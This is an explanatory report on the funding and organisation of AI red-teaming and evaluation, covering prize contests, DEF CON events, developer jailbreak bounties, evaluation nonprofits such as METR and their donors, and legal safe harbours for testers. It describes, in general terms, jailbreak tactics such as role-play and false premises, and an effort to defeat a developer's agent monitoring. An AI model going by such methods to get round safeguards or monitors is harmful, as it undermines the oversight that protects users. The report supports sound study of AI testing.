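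If the same work would have cost $50 an hour at market rates, the organiser gets $60,000 worth of labour for $6,000 in prizes. The actual saving is smaller because many entries are duplicates or unusable, and somebody has to judge them all. Entrants may also value the practice or enjoy the problem. But a contest moves the risk of an unproductive search from the organiser to the entrants, whereas a salaried evaluator is paid even for a week in which they find nothing.

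The chances of winning are also uneven. Humane Intelligence's published lists for its four sets show that one entrant won in three of them and five others won in two. Kucenko and colleagues found that winners of bias bounties mostly had quantitative backgrounds, often in AI, even though most of the contests were open to the public. Some people evidently become good at contests, and a newcomer who knows a harm from experience but can't code may have little chance of winning.

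### Two events at DEF CON

DEF CON is a hacking conference held every August in Las Vegas. In 2023 its AI Village, a volunteer community, worked with Humane Intelligence and the nonprofit SeedAI to let the public red-team models from eight developers: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. The White House backed the event, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers, provided the software. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people sent more than 165,000 messages.

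Each participant sat at a laptop for 50 minutes and chose from a list of challenges, such as making a model state a political falsehood or reveal a hidden credit card number. Each success earned points. The three top scorers each won a graphics processor, and everyone else took part for the experience. Participants sent an average of 74 messages each. If each person had a single session, testing totaled about 1,870 hours.

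Some of the most successful methods looked like ordinary use. Participants asked a model to write a story or play a part, or slipped a false claim into the background of a question, and the model went along with it. Users can do the same by accident, and a filter designed to catch obvious attacks may miss it.

The event was better at finding kinds of failure than at measuring how often they occur. Participants had only fifty minutes, too little for a long investigation, and they chose their own challenges, so the success rates partly reflect what they liked to try. The organisers hid the models' names from participants and did not publish a ranking of the companies. That probably made it easier for eight competitors to take part, but a hospital choosing between their products could learn little from the results.

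The 2024 event tested one system, the Open Language Model (OLMo) from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research institute. Entrants had to write reports instead of collecting points. The organisers gave OLMo deliberately ambitious documentation and challenged hackers to show that the model fell short of it. McGregor and colleagues, who include members of the panel that judged the reports, count 495 participants and 200 reports. A report had to satisfy three criteria:

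- **Significance:** the problem matters.
- **Evidence:** the data support the claim.
- **Consistency:** the behaviour contradicts the model's documentation.

The software recorded every prompt and answer, so participants couldn't show the panel only the failures. The panel came from the Allen Institute and a safety research organisation it worked with, the UL Research Institutes. Volunteers from the AI Village supported the panel, and other volunteers took the participants' side, helping them understand objections and improve their reports. The organisers thought the event would have failed without this face-to-face help.

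The panel rejected most reports at the first stage because they showed only that one prompt had produced one bad answer. To keep participants engaged, it began paying $50 for interesting single prompts and $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. Participants responded with large numbers of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and at the end of the first day the panel stopped paying $50 for them. Both decisions frustrated one security engineer, but he eventually won two $500 payments and a $1,000 prize for the best body of work. He earned $2,350 in total, almost a third of the $7,400 the panel paid out from its $10,000 pool.

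Another participant, with a background in policy research, noticed that the documentation seemed to allow using OLMo for legal advice. The model gave such advice readily and sometimes made it up, so the panel changed the documentation to rule out that use. The panel also discovered that the organisers had connected OLMo to its safety filter more permissively than they had intended. These findings are modest, but each was specific enough for the developer to act on, which is rare for a public event.

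The developer's representatives still decided which criticisms of their model deserved payment. The published paper and documentation changes let outsiders check some of those decisions. The effort would be hard to repeat every month, since each report resembled a small scientific paper and needed a reviewer who understood the subject.

### Bounties run by developers

By late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were running their own bounties. Both pay for biological jailbreaks, which get a model to give dangerous help with biology. OpenAI opened a public safety bounty in March 2026 that pays up to $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. In July it doubled the top reward in its private biology programme (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* sets out similar terms for an ongoing programme on HackerOne.

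| Programme | Who may join | What it pays for | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty | The public | Security holes in OpenAI's software | $172,000 with bonuses |
| OpenAI safety bounty | The public | Harmful actions by AI agents, leaks of company information, ways around account controls | $7,500 |
| OpenAI biology bounty | Applicants OpenAI accepts | Universal jailbreaks on biological questions | $50,000 |
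| Anthropic safety bounty | Applicants Anthropic accepts | Universal jailbreaks on biological questions | $35,000 |

The top security reward is about 23 times the top reward in OpenAI's public safety bounty. Kayser-Bril's 2021 explanation may still apply, because a security hole directly threatens the company and its customers. The biology rewards show that developers will also pay well for reports of safety problems when they fear a particular catastrophe.

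These programmes are poorly suited to faults that build up slowly. OpenAI's public safety bounty excludes ordinary jailbreaks. OpenAI considers faults outside the listed categories case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Evidence that ChatGPT gave slightly worse career advice to women would be important, but the person who found it might not be able to name a discrete fix.

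The private programmes also restrict what testers may say. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) placed all prompts, answers, findings and communications under a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's testers may reveal that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but need permission to disclose a jailbreak even after the company has fixed it. Anthropic may use, keep and publish whatever testers submit. There is good reason for secrecy here, because attackers could use a working method to extract dangerous biological information, and a method that no longer works on one model may work on another. But secrecy also lets the developer decide what the public learns. Twitter's contest let entrants publish their findings after a delay.

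Unlike most outsiders, accepted testers get free access from Anthropic to a version of its latest model with the same safeguards as the public one. This lets them run tests that would otherwise be expensive, but they give up the freedom to publish, which independent evaluation also requires.

Bounties can pay as little as the contests. When Anthropic tested a prototype of its safeguards, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months trying to break it. The company offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, and nobody found one. Even if one person had won the full amount, it would have averaged at most $5 for each hour the group worked. A public challenge in February 2025 paid better. It attracted 339 researchers, and four teams earned $55,000 between them, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic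 learned something useful in both cases, because a long search that finds nothing is evidence that the safeguards work, but a bounty pays only the people who find a flaw.

### A contest to write the test

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark that used prizes to attract questions. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI announced it in September 2024 and asked experts around the world for questions at the limits of human knowledge. They offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, a total of $500,000. Anyone whose question they accepted could also become a co-author of the paper.

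Contributors submitted questions with answers, and the organisers' software tested each question on several leading models. If the models failed, the question went to human reviewers. About 70,000 attempts produced roughly 13,000 questions that the models failed to answer correctly. The final exam has 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 contributors. At most 550 questions could earn money, so most of the accepted ones earned only authorship. The organisers could attract people whose time would have been very expensive, partly because academics already work for authorship.

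Filtering for questions that models fail lets through hard questions, but also questions whose official answer is wrong. Human reviewers were supposed to catch the wrong answers, but their instructions did not require them to verify an answer in full if that would take more than five minutes. The prizes brought in plenty of difficult questions, but the organisers did not pay for enough checking. In 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI for science, estimated that published research contradicted about 29 percent of the exam's answers in chemistry and biology.

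### Who gains from public testing

Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, note that companies often reward outside experts for this work with prestige, free use of a model or the prospect of a job instead of money. The essay draws on earlier research on digital labour and was written by researchers at Microsoft, which develops AI. Volunteer events depend on developers to grant access and act on what volunteers find.

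Their most serious objection concerns people from groups that AI systems harm. A company testing for racism may want testers who have experienced it, and so may ask them to relive it to improve its product. Gillespie and colleagues warn that such requests can become extractive and exploitative. Kucenko and colleagues describe a workshop on queer people's views of bias bounties that raised related dangers. Bounty participants might have to reveal their sexuality or read abusive material to explain a harm, while the company alone decides whether to change anything. The workshop's organisers concluded that bounties can't be effective unless the affected communities own them.

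Red teaming can also cause distress. A good tester may have to think like a harasser or a trafficker and then read what the model produces. Gillespie and colleagues compare this with content moderation, which has left some workers with post-traumatic stress disorder, but concede that there is little research on red teamers. The 2023 DEF CON event had therapists on call. Nobody used them, which the organisers took as a sign that the event was safe. Gillespie and colleagues reply that people may need help without asking for it.

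Organisers of public events can answer that people were already doing the work for free. Twitter's users had found the cropping problem themselves, and Twitter said it wanted to recognise and reward people who had historically done such work unpaid. But it gave nothing to the users who had first complained, and the Algorithmic Justice League criticised it for this.

Their stronger argument is that outsiders notice different things. Twitter's staff had already studied the cropping tool, but entrants reported harms to veterans, religious groups, disabled people and speakers of non-Western languages. Gillespie and colleagues accept that the 2023 DEF CON event brought in a wider range of people than most companies' own teams, including novices and children. McGregor and colleagues argue that "without effective citizen testing, AI systems are tested on citizens themselves."

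This is a good reason to invite the public, but not to expect them to work for nothing. An organiser that wants people with particular experience can pay them for their time, whether or not they find a fault, and keep prizes as a bonus. That would cost more and reach fewer people, so a small nonprofit may still prefer a contest. A company preparing to sell the product has less excuse for relying on prizes alone. The Department of Defense's contest offered a compromise by paying $250 to entrants who passed its qualification stage. Its $24,000 pool could cover 32 of these payments after the three main prizes.

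## Donor-funded evaluation nonprofits

Thousands of people can test a public product in a contest, but developers are reluctant to give that many strangers access to an unreleased model. From 2022, nonprofits with full-time staff took over the tests that needed such access. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a group in Berkeley, California, that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most capable AI agents. Donors pay for nearly all its work.

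### Why the hardest tests needed a payroll

A developer that lends out an unreleased model trusts outsiders with a trade secret. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy, with the strictest for unreleased models. METR gives each of these models an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers testing a model may read its output. METR checks the background of new staff, then trains them with mock questioning. They learn, for instance, that telling a friend METR has no access to one model can reveal which models it does have.

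EleutherAI's volunteers worked in open channels, so they could not have kept secrets the way METR does. METR's confidentiality rules also limit what its evaluators may say. Staff may not use non-public information to comment on a company, and METR asks them to avoid sweeping remarks about what no laboratory can yet do, except in official communications. Keeping secrets also takes constant work. According to METR's *Updates*, attackers stole a METR key for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

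The work also takes too long to do on evenings and weekends. One METR employee spent three weeks in early 2026 trying to defeat the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Building the tests takes even longer. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs. To measure that time, METR has to pay people to do the tasks. Most of the original tasks took contractors eight hours or less, and by late 2025 frontier models could complete many of them, so METR was building longer ones. If three contractors each spent 40 hours on a new task at $100 an hour, METR would spend $12,000 to time that task before running a model on it.

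People who can do this work can also get jobs at the companies being evaluated. METR's job advertisement *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* offered $286,000 to $503,000 a year. An earlier METR advertisement for research engineers offered $180,000 to $420,000. METR describes its base salaries as competitive with those of the top AI companies, but companies can also offer shares, which a nonprofit cannot. Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) puts METR's staff at about 35. If all of them earned the midpoint of the newer range, which is unlikely, salaries alone would cost about $13.8 million a year.

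### From ARC Evals to METR

Beth Barnes left her research job at OpenAI in 2022 to form ARC Evals, according to Wikipedia's *METR*. It was the evaluation arm of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit that Paul Christiano had founded after leaving OpenAI. That year the group worked informally with Anthropic and OpenAI on what METR now calls the first independent safety evaluations.

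Some people thought these tests were audits. In a statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR objected that they were "informal pilots" and that nobody should think it had audited GPT-4 or Claude. It said its priority was the science of evaluation, and that it wanted to design procedures that governments, companies or other outsiders could use.

In September 2023 ARC Evals announced that it would leave ARC, and in December it became a separate nonprofit named METR. It still used outsiders for part of the work, and that month it offered a bounty for ideas, specifications and working versions of hard tasks for AI agents. It had also begun to advise on company policy, and in September had made the case for responsible scaling policies, in which a developer promises stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. Many developers have since adopted policies based on this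 idea, so METR now reviews companies whose safety commitments follow an approach it helped design.

METR's budget has grown quickly. Late in 2025 it wanted about $5 million for each of three lines of work in the coming year. In August 2026 it reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months.

### Who pays for METR

The first grant on an institutional scale came in October 2024 through The Audacious Project, a funding initiative at the conference organisation TED that brings together donors such as the Gates Foundation, Emerson Collective and MacKenzie Scott. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) gives the total as about $38 million for Canary, a collaboration with the research institute RAND to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities. About $17 million of this was for METR.

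METR now thanks a long list of supporters, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the UK government's AI Security Institute and "individuals from Jane Street", a trading firm. Some of the money comes through pooled funds, in which an adviser combines many people's gifts and chooses the recipients. The list ends with "many others" and gives no amounts, so readers can't tell whether one donor supplies a tenth of METR's money or most of it.

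METR also earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office, the EU body that oversees general-purpose models, on assessing the risk of losing control of AI. METR says it has accepted no funding from AI companies, but it does accept "significant free tokens" from them, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Tokens are the small units of text by which developers charge for using a model. Gyges objects that they are the main thing these companies sell and values METR's supply at millions of dollars, though METR has not put a price on it.

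### A stricter rule on gifts

In 2025 METR was still open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, except senior decision-makers, as long as these gifts made up less than half of its funding. With a budget of $10 million, that limit would have allowed almost $5 million from people whose wealth depended on the companies METR was testing.

METR now refuses gifts "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees", according to its *Why donate?*. The phrase "at the direction of" covers gifts from donor-advised funds, which are accounts that legally belong to a charity but pay out on the donor's advice. Many rich people give this way, and without the phrase an Anthropic engineer could still donate through her fund. The published wording does not mention former employees or people who own shares in a developer without working there.

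Transluce, another evaluation nonprofit, accepts donations from AI developers' employees and discloses them. In 2025, 32 percent of its revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6 percent from OpenAI employees, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. All of this money was unrestricted, meaning the donors did not specify how Transluce should spend it. Staff with a significant financial interest in a developer may not evaluate that developer's systems, and Transluce owns no shares in AI developers. The disclosure lets readers see the risk of relying on these donors, which is considerable because Transluce would have to replace almost a third of its revenue if the Anthropic employees stopped donating.

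METR's stricter rule removes that pressure, but it also means turning away people who understand the dangers and have the money to help address them. Apollo Research disagrees that evaluators should avoid payment, and argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that they deserve fair compensation for their work.

METR's conflict-of-interest policy, quoted in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), sets a separate test for METR's own staff. Staff list every potential conflict of the people working on a risk assessment, along with what each person contributed. They then ask whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would trust the assessment materially less if all of this were published.

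Whether an evaluator has a conflict of interest depends on her role as well as her relationships. If her husband works at the company under review, most readers would trust the result less if she designed the main test and decided whether the model passed, but few would mind if she only drew charts that a colleague checked. METR promises to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest in its reports.

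One weakness of the test is that METR's own staff have to guess what an outsider would think. The test also deals with individuals, so it is less suited to a conflict that a whole organisation shares. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that these ties would probably disqualify METR under the rules for accountants, who can't audit people they have lived with or dated, and suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts in public. This is a good suggestion because someone outside METR would then judge the conflicts.

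### Epoch AI's donors

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the progress of AI and runs benchmarks, publishes amounts as well as names. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations of $70,000 or more, the earliest from June 2022 and the latest from October 2026. Adding up every gift with a stated amount gives these totals:

| Donor | Stated gifts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $47,845,707 | 95.6% |
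| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $646,000 | 1.3% |
| Jaan Tallinn | $600,000 | 1.2% |
| Likith Govindaiah | $400,000 | 0.8% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | $200,000 | 0.4% |
| Sentinel Bio | $165,000 | 0.3% |
| Girish Sastry | $100,000 | 0.2% |
| Carl Shulman | $100,000 | 0.2% |
| **Total** | **$50,056,707** | **100%** |

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest donor. A single gift of $22.7 million in October 2026 accounts for 45 percent of the total, but Coefficient's share would still be 92 percent without it.

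These shares count only large gifts with stated amounts. Epoch does not disclose donations under $70,000, the size of a Schmidt Sciences grant towards a collection of unsolved mathematics problems, or its earnings from contracts, which include work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the EU AI Office. The missing gifts probably make little difference, because they would have to total more than $3.1 million to bring Coefficient's share of donations below 90 percent. That would take at least 45 gifts just under $70,000 or a very large grant from Schmidt Sciences. The contracts could matter more, and nobody outside Epoch can work out Coefficient's share of its total income.

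Most of Coefficient's money came as general support. Epoch names a narrower purpose for only $3.4 million of it, mainly a public tracker of data centres. General support gives Epoch more freedom than commissioned studies would, but Epoch still has to ask the same donor for the next grant. When choosing partners, Epoch considers whether it will keep full editorial independence over anything it can publish.

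Epoch also invests part of its reserves in semiconductor and AI shares, reasoning that gains would give it more money in the futures where its work matters most. This is a sensible hedge for an organisation whose costs rise as AI advances, but it gives Epoch, unlike Transluce, a small financial stake in the industry it measures.

### How the main funders choose

Coefficient Giving advises donors, chiefly Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has directed more than $4 billion across all its causes since 2014, according to the University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025). Its staff investigate possible grants and recommend them for approval. Some grants go to groups the staff already know, and others go to applicants who respond to a public request for proposals on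 a subject Coefficient announces. Its 2025 request on technical AI safety offered about $40 million across 21 research areas.

The process gives the funder a large say in the subject and the applicant a say in the details. According to Longterm Wiki's *Princeton University — AI R&D Benchmark*, Open Philanthropy asked for benchmarks that tested AI agents on consequential real-world tasks, and gave $863,143 to a Princeton University project led by Arvind Narayanan to measure how well AI can do AI research. Narayanan is a prominent sceptic of grand predictions about AI, so the funder does not pay only people who share its outlook. But a proposal to test how chatbots treat tenants, for example, would not have fit that request.

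Applicants can find this frustrating. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an essay on AI safety funding, quotes the founder of Coordinal Research, who described the field as "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them." Coefficient had declined his request for $1 million, so he is hardly neutral. He also said that the funder worked in six-month grant cycles and had no contact with him during a cycle, so he was living on his savings.

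The Survival and Flourishing Fund divides its grant decisions among several advisers. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has supplied most of its money. Each adviser estimates how valuable successive amounts would be to each applicant. For example, an adviser might rate the first $200,000 for a benchmark team much higher than the next $300,000. A program then simulates how each adviser would spend the money, giving each portion to the applicant for whom that adviser values it most. One enthusiastic adviser can therefore win money for a group that the others would have rejected. The donors decide how much weight to give each adviser and can adjust the results.

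Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy individuals and also runs pooled funds, for which its staff choose the recipients. Schmidt Sciences, founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, works more like a conventional science funder, with research programmes and calls for proposals. A nonprofit funded by all four is more secure than one with a single donor, although the four share many contacts and interests.

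### What the fall of FTX showed

In 2022 AI safety groups briefly had another large source of money. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched a philanthropic fund in February and planned to give away at least $100 million that year. FTX went bankrupt in November, the fund's staff resigned, and groups lost grants they had counted on. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates the loss to AI safety at roughly $32 million a year.

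Grantees could also lose money they had already received, since it might rightfully belong to FTX's customers. ARC, which was still METR's parent, had received $1.25 million from FTX's foundation and said it would return the money. Grantees could not have avoided this risk by choosing or running their projects more carefully, because it came from the source of the donor's fortune.

A nonprofit that depends on a few large grants has uneven revenue even when no donor collapses. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, had revenue of $10 million in 2023 but only $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. The fall doesn't show that its donors had left, since a charity may record a multi-year grant in the year a donor promises it. But an organisation with such uneven revenue has to save in good years to pay its staff in the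 others.

### The funders' ties to Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators such as METR employee-like access, and critics began asking who funded METR. They argued that Coefficient Giving is tied to Anthropic by marriage, friendship and shares, and that groups that depend on its grants cannot judge the company fairly. Critics have much better evidence for the link between the company and the funder than for the link between the funder and the evaluator, and their argument needs both.

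Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and used to run it. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister, and he joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025, as a company spokesperson confirmed to Fortune (2025). *Anthropic is not being consistently candid* adds that Dario Amodei once shared a house with Karnofsky and Christiano, while Amodei and Christiano were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. In 2022, when Karnofsky was one of its two chief executives, Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million for ARC, where METR began.

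Staff also move between the organisations. Gyges points out that several prominent METR employees previously held senior roles at Coefficient. Bak-Coleman says Page Hedley worked for OpenAI, a research centre at Georgetown University and Longview before becoming chief executive of Guidelight, another evaluation group. Some movement is inevitable because few people have the skills to test frontier models. A former employee may know a company's weak points best, but may also hope to be rehired or be reluctant to embarrass old friends.

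Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires staff who investigate grants to list relatives, partners, close friends, former employers and financial interests that might overlap with their work. Its lawyers then recommend a remedy, from telling the people who approve the grant about the conflict to taking the investigator off it. Staff also may not trade shares on a restricted list. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* is therefore wrong to conclude that AI safety has no safeguards of this kind. It also reports finding no evidence that Karnofsky's job had influenced a grant. The larger gap is that the published policy covers the private interests of Coefficient's staff but has no rule about what its main donor owns.

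The shareholding charge centers on what the donor owns. In a post on X calling for a congressional investigation, Bass (2026) wrote that Moskovitz had put Anthropic stock into Good Ventures. According to Bass, the stake grew from $500 million in early 2025 to more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later and now makes up most of the foundation's portfolio. That roughly 15-fold growth is plausible. Fortune gave Anthropic's value as $60 billion in February 2025, and Gyges called it a trillion-dollar business in September 2026, a rise of about 17-fold. Only the foundation's accounts could confirm the size of the stake and its share of the portfolio.

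If Bass is right about the portfolio, the foundation's grants depend heavily on one company, as FTX's did. A serious failure at Anthropic could reduce the value of the shares that pay for safety research just when the public most needs it. Anthropic's planned stock-market listing should make it easier for the foundation to sell some shares and spread the risk.

Bass then claims that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll", which the evidence does not support. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, and neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures appears on its donor list. The list is incomplete, so either may still have given money.

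Gyges alleges more specifically that METR's recent funding includes $10 million that Coefficient had passed through RAND. Coefficient did grant RAND $10 million over three years in September 2025 for its work on Canary, the project it shares with METR, according to the funder's description reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing*. That description does not mention METR as a recipient. RAND's *Canary* says that The Audacious Project funds the two organisations jointly, and that RAND's own discretionary funds and partners support related research. RAND could have passed some of Coefficient's grant to METR, but none of these accounts shows that it did, and Gyges admits having no proof that the parties had such an understanding. Even the full $10 million would be only about a seventh of the commitments METR announced in August 2026.

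Links between METR's other funders and Anthropic's owners are better documented. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt also took part. METR thanks Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Jane Street, whose employees have given to METR, has also invested in Anthropic. METR's rule therefore bars gifts from a junior Anthropic engineer with a few shares but allows them from people and foundations with far larger stakes.

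Defenders can reply that shares held by a charitable foundation don't make anyone richer, because the foundation has to spend the proceeds on its causes. Bak-Coleman anticipates this and answers that public trust depends on the funding structure as well as on people's intentions. He asks how readers would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and the oil money reached the inspectors through a charity. The comparison is fair when it comes to trust, but it is less helpful for predicting what an evaluator will do. Many of these donors became interested in AI because they thought it might be catastrophic, and a foundation with that concern has a strong reason to want accurate warnings.

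It is unclear whether the money would bias METR towards reassuring or alarming findings. Bass argues that METR can't risk harming Anthropic, but also that the same donors finance exaggerated fears about AI because those fears make Anthropic's models seem powerful and bring regulation that suits the company. On this account, both reassuring and alarming reports would benefit Anthropic, so METR's findings can't be used to test the charge.

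The available results are mixed. In its March 2026 work at Anthropic, METR found several new weaknesses in the company's monitoring and published an account of them. SaferAI, a nonprofit that scores developers' safety practices, has Tallinn as its main funder and an Anthropic researcher on its advisory board, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. It lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 and then to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5, but still ranked the company first. These cases show that such groups sometimes criticise Anthropic, but not whether groups with other donors would have been harsher.

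The second step in the critics' argument holds for Epoch, because Epoch reports that nearly all its large gifts came from Coefficient. The September critics focused mainly on METR, for which that step is weakest. If METR published the size of each large gift, as Epoch does, outsiders could settle most of the dispute about its donors by adding up the amounts.

METR's rule may soon become harder to apply. In January 2026 all seven of Anthropic's co-founders pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, which *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimated at up to $37.8 billion at the company's valuation at the time. METR could not accept a gift from any of them while they work at Anthropic. But a founder could give to a pooled fund whose managers then independently chose to fund METR. METR would then receive money from a frontier company employee who had not directed it there.

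## Access, computing credits and legal protection

METR refuses money from AI companies but accepts free tokens from them. Other in-kind support includes model access, free computing credits and legal protection. Donors can pay for computing and lawyers, but only the developer can permit tests that its terms of service forbid.

In-kind support matters most to people without salaries. A university can often pay its researchers' computing bills and defend them if a developer complains, but a volunteer pays for every query and may lose the account they use for all their other work.

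### Credits and researcher access schemes

OpenAI and Anthropic give selected researchers free use of their models, and cloud companies such as Google, Microsoft and Oracle have given researchers free computing. Applicants usually describe a project, and successful ones receive a fixed amount of credit or access for a limited time. Adan and colleagues compared the published terms of nine such sources of support, most of them companies, and found that none offered long-term access that renewed automatically. None of the commercial schemes disclosed its rules on what recipients could publish, so applicants can't tell in advance whether a damaging result would count against them when they next apply.

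Access can also depend on contacts. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reported a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees helped, and that applicants without connections might never hear back. They also suggested a more innocent explanation, that companies had too few staff to handle the applications. Their evidence was informal conversations among colleagues, not a count of who applied and who succeeded.

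### The risks of testing without permission

Anyone can pay to use a public model, but they must accept the developer's terms. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI in November 2025. All five had clauses against abusing the platform, which often covered getting around a model's safeguards. Davidson and colleagues concluded that the terms would prohibit independent researchers from showing how easily those safeguards fail.

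Other clauses affect researchers who never try to break a model. OpenAI required its own review and approval for any national security use of its services, but gave no direct link for requesting a review. Anthropic barred users from building systems that infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. A psychologist who wanted to measure how well Claude recognises sadness would have to guess whether the ban applied to her. Davidson and colleagues propose a standard "Research Use" addendum that would permit genuine research under ethical oversight. University researchers usually have an ethics board for this, but a hobbyist would have to find one.

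Developers can enforce their terms by closing accounts. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had found that its image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". The company gave no refunds, so the artist soon lost hundreds of dollars. It also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it difficult to open new accounts.

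Researchers also worry about lawsuits. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets them sue people who bypass technical measures that control access to copyrighted work. It is unclear how a court would apply either law to someone who uses prompts to bypass a chatbot's safeguards. The Department of Justice said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security researchers, but that policy doesn't stop companies from suing, and it may not cover testing for bias.

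Most of the legal threats that Longpre and colleagues cite come from computer security and social media research. Their closest AI example is OpenAI's claim, in its copyright dispute with The New York Times, that the newspaper's research into OpenAI's model amounted to hacking. The evidence for account bans is therefore better than the evidence for lawsuits, although a lawsuit would harm an unpaid tester far more. Longpre and colleagues also describe researchers avoiding trouble by choosing milder tests, such as studying text instead of more disturbing images. Nobody knows how many researchers gave up, because the conversations included only people who had gone ahead with their tests.

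### Two safe harbours

A safe harbour is a promise of protection for people who follow agreed rules. Longpre and colleagues asked developers to make two such promises.

Under the legal safe harbour, a developer would promise not to sue or threaten anyone who did good-faith research under its rules for disclosing faults. It would treat the research as authorised, waive any terms that forbade it, and make the tester's good faith known if somebody else sued. Testers would have to test only the permitted systems, avoid other people's data, report faults promptly and keep the details secret for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

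The technical safe harbour would protect researchers' accounts. The developer would make reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith researchers and could not restrict a study because its findings might hurt the company. It would also offer an open appeals process and restore accounts it had closed by mistake.

Suppose a volunteer asks an image generator for 100 pictures of a politician taking a bribe, to find out how often it refuses. An automatic filter detects the forbidden requests and closes her account. She would need the technical safe harbour to get her account back and finish the test, and the legal one to protect her from a lawsuit over it.

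Both promises depend on who decides what counts as good faith. In early 2024 Meta and Anthropic reserved that decision for themselves, even for ordinary security research, so a company embarrassed by a finding could declare that the researcher had acted in bad faith. Longpre and colleagues therefore wanted outsiders either to approve researchers in advance or to review suspensions afterwards. Under advance approval, universities and nonprofits such as EleutherAI would give access to researchers they trusted and take responsibility for any misuse. That could work well for a volunteer who belongs to such a group, but somebody working alone would depend more on the review of suspensions.

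One objection is that criminals could pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection covers only people who can later show that they followed the rules, so an attacker would gain nothing. This reply works well for legal protection but less well for account access. If a developer leaves an account open while its owner extracts instructions for a weapon, the owner will still have the instructions after a later ruling of bad faith. Advance approval therefore makes more sense for research on the most dangerous subjects, while appeals against account suspensions make more sense for the rest.

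A developer also can't waive criminal law. Testing whether an image generator will produce child sexual abuse material may be a crime, and only governments can create an exception.

### Which developers have adopted them

AI companies' legal protections generally covered only security research. After reading an early draft of the proposal *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, OpenAI extended its protection to academic research on model safety, though it left the limits unclear. The Knight First Amendment Institute's article of the same title named Cohere as another exception. About a year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

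In January 2026 the bug bounty platform HackerOne (2026) announced the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a standard promise that any company can adopt. A company that adopts it commits not to sue or report good-faith testers, even if they bypass its technical protections. The statement covers tests for any "unintended outcome", which is broad enough to include bias. It also exempts testers from conflicting terms of service "on a limited basis".

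This wording provides most of the legal safe harbour but little of the technical one. It doesn't require the company to hear appeals, restore accounts or let an outsider settle disputes about good faith. It also applies only to research that the tester reports to the company.

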